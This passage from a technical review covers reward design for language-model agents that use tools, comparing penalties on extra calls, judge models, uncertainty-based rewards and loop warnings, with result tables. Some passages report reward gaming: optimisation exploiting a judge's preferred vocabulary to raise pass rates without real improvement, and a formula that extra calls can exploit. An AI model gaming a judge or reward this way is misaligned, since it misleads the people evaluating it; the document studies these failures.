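Because this factor multiplies the reward, it has no effect on a wrong answer that earns zero. If every attempt at a mathematics problem is well formed but wrong, all the attempts still earn zero, whereas a fixed deduction would create differences between them for GRPO to magnify.

Most questions are hard for the model at first, so the penalty starts small and grows as the model improves. An extra call is more likely to be unnecessary on a question that the model almost always gets right. The case for fading a rule out also depends on how many of the penalised calls are wasteful, so the two approaches are consistent even though they change the penalty in opposite directions.

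The penalty still falls on useful checks. An agent that reliably answers after one search loses about half its reward if it searches again to confirm the answer. A lucky guess can also distort the penalty, because one correct attempt without tools sets *c*<sub>min</sub> to zero, and then every search counts as extra.

Another flaw in the printed formula is that extra calls can reduce the penalty for bad formatting. A badly formatted attempt receives a reward of −1, which the formula multiplies by the same factor. On the easiest question in the table, two extra calls would shrink the penalty from −1 to −0.24.

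The results for the two Qwen2.5 models show where the savings came from.

| Model and type of question | Score, GRPO → new method | Calls per question, GRPO → new method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, mathematics | 51.7 → 55.0 | 1.13 → 0.97 |
| 3 billion parameters, factual | 36.3 → 42.9 | 2.54 → 2.01 |
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 60.2 → 63.5 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| 7 billion parameters, factual | 46.8 → 51.6 | 2.87 → 2.08 |

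The larger model made fewer calls only on factual questions, where it had searched almost three times per question after training with GRPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from this model's training, calls on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, rose from 1.99 to 3.49, and the score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. The penalty therefore seems to have removed calls that weren't helping. It doesn't account for the whole gain in accuracy, because removing a separate change to how training weights individual tokens lowered the score by a similar amount.

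The experiments give weaker support to the argument against uniform penalties. Chen and colleagues criticise a method called OTC for penalising all tool use, but they don't include it in their comparison. They did find that a very large β reduced accuracy. They also acknowledge that existing benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems, so a proper test of unnecessary tool use would need questions ranging from easy to hard.

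### Scoring what a call contributes

A judge model can consider why an agent repeated a call, which a count of calls can't show. But its instructions can contain the same mistaken assumption as a fixed rule. In *Spurious Tool Use*, for example, the instructions required the judge to treat double-checking as unnecessary.

Optimisation can also exploit a judge's bias towards certain wording. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system had become no more precise at identifying defects. The model was not trained in this case, but reinforcement learning can exploit the same weakness, which is why Wang and colleagues added fixed checks to their judge.

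Another option is to score each call using the model's own probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) rewards a call for reducing the model's uncertainty and ties that reward to whether the task succeeds. A check that makes the model more confident could therefore earn credit, while a pointless repeat should earn little.

Rewarding calls that make a model more confident can reward bad calls, because a misleading search result can also raise confidence. Tying the reward to success reduces this problem but can't remove it, since an attempt can succeed despite a bad call. The method also compares all the calls for a question with each other, so if the first search removes most of the uncertainty, later calls tend to score below average even when they are useful. Ma, Yang and colleagues found that an agent made fewer calls when its training compared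 early and late calls in this way.

The next table applies several of these methods to three things an agent might do in the tower task.

| Method | Checks with `498 + 330` | Runs `828 - 330` again | Searches for the towers in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram detector | Probably flags it | Flags it | Ignores it |
| Exact-repeat rule | Ignores it | Flags it | Ignores it |
| Exact match with a reference | Penalises it | Penalises it | Penalises it |
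| Final database state | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Difficulty-dependent penalty | Penalises it on easy questions | Penalises it on easy questions | Ignores it |
| Reward for lower uncertainty | Credits it if confidence rises | Gives little or no credit | Credits useful searches |

Only the exact-repeat rule and the uncertainty reward can distinguish the check from the pointless rerun. The exact-repeat rule takes far less compute, but it misses reworded searches and would wrongly flag a second look at an inbox.

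### Warning the agent instead

Software can also send the agent a message when it detects a possible loop during a task, without changing the reward. The agent can ignore a false alarm, and the message doesn't alter the model's behaviour on later tasks.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 90 software bugs in Python, C++ and Java. Three models tried to fix each bug once without warnings and once with each of four kinds of warning. The last column counts the warnings that led to a real correction, excluding those the judge considered unjustified or unclear.

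| Warning | Bugs fixed, out of 270 attempts | Warnings followed by a real correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | – |
| Brief reminder | 105 | 67.8% |
| Reminder with fixed advice | 104 | 59.2% |
| Reminder and tool output arranged as JSON | 99 | 52.6% |
| Advice written by a second model | 103 | 56.1% |

The agents often changed course after a warning, but they fixed about as many bugs as without warnings. With brief reminders, they fixed 15 bugs that they had missed without warnings and missed 11 that they had fixed without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the estimated changes in token use were also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

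The correction rates don't show how often the warning caused the change, because an agent may leave a loop without help. In a pilot study, one model made an identical repeat call on three occasions without receiving a warning, and each time it moved on at the next step. After a warning, it moved on immediately in 58% to 89% of cases, depending on the detector. These samples are tiny, but they led Yang and colleagues to warn the agent only after three identical calls in a row.

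Warnings can also interrupt a sensible repair. In one pilot task, the testing program pytest was missing. The agent installed it when there were no warnings, but with warnings it first tried to write code that didn't need pytest, and installed it only after further failures. The failed call was a normal step towards the solution, but the warning seems to have steered the agent away from installing pytest at first.

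The effects of warnings may also be brief. Agents stopped repeating an identical call immediately after 80 of 164 warnings, but in 60 of those cases they started another repetition later in the same task. Since the warnings don't change the model, the software has to keep monitoring every new task.

### Minimal or detailed rewards?

Reward designs for tool use range from a single pass-or-fail score to scores with many parts. *MATCH* (2026) contrasts Tool-N1's binary reward with the partial credit in *ToolRL* and with Tool-Zero, which changes how strict partial credit is during training.

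Shang and colleagues argue for using as few rules as possible. Agents explore in varied and unpredictable ways, so every extra rule risks introducing a bias, penalising useful behaviour or failing to carry over to another style of reasoning. The repetition detector supports this argument, as does the loss of accuracy in *CoRT* when the penalty for failed code was large.

The argument for detailed rewards is that a correct-or-wrong reward misses things such as progress in failed attempts and broken calls in successful ones. In *MENTOR*, a validity bonus nearly eliminated invalid calls, which an answer-only reward had not done. In the *EnvFactory* experiment, rewarding only the final state did worse than rewarding the calls as well, which also counts against the view that a minimal reward is enough.

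The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments. Shang and colleagues keep a minimal reward, but their Resample on Correct method still applies fixed rules when choosing among correct attempts. Their experience suggests that counting failed calls works for this purpose, while using an n-gram detector doesn't. A program can verify that a call failed, but not that a repetition was pointless.

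*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) uses a detailed score only to rank failed attempts by how close they came to success. The agent therefore loses nothing by succeeding in an unexpected way, and it still learns which failed attempts came closer. In the original group of four attempts at the tower task, such a score could place rollout C, with its two sensible searches, above rollout D, with its three broken calls, but it would still leave A and B equal.
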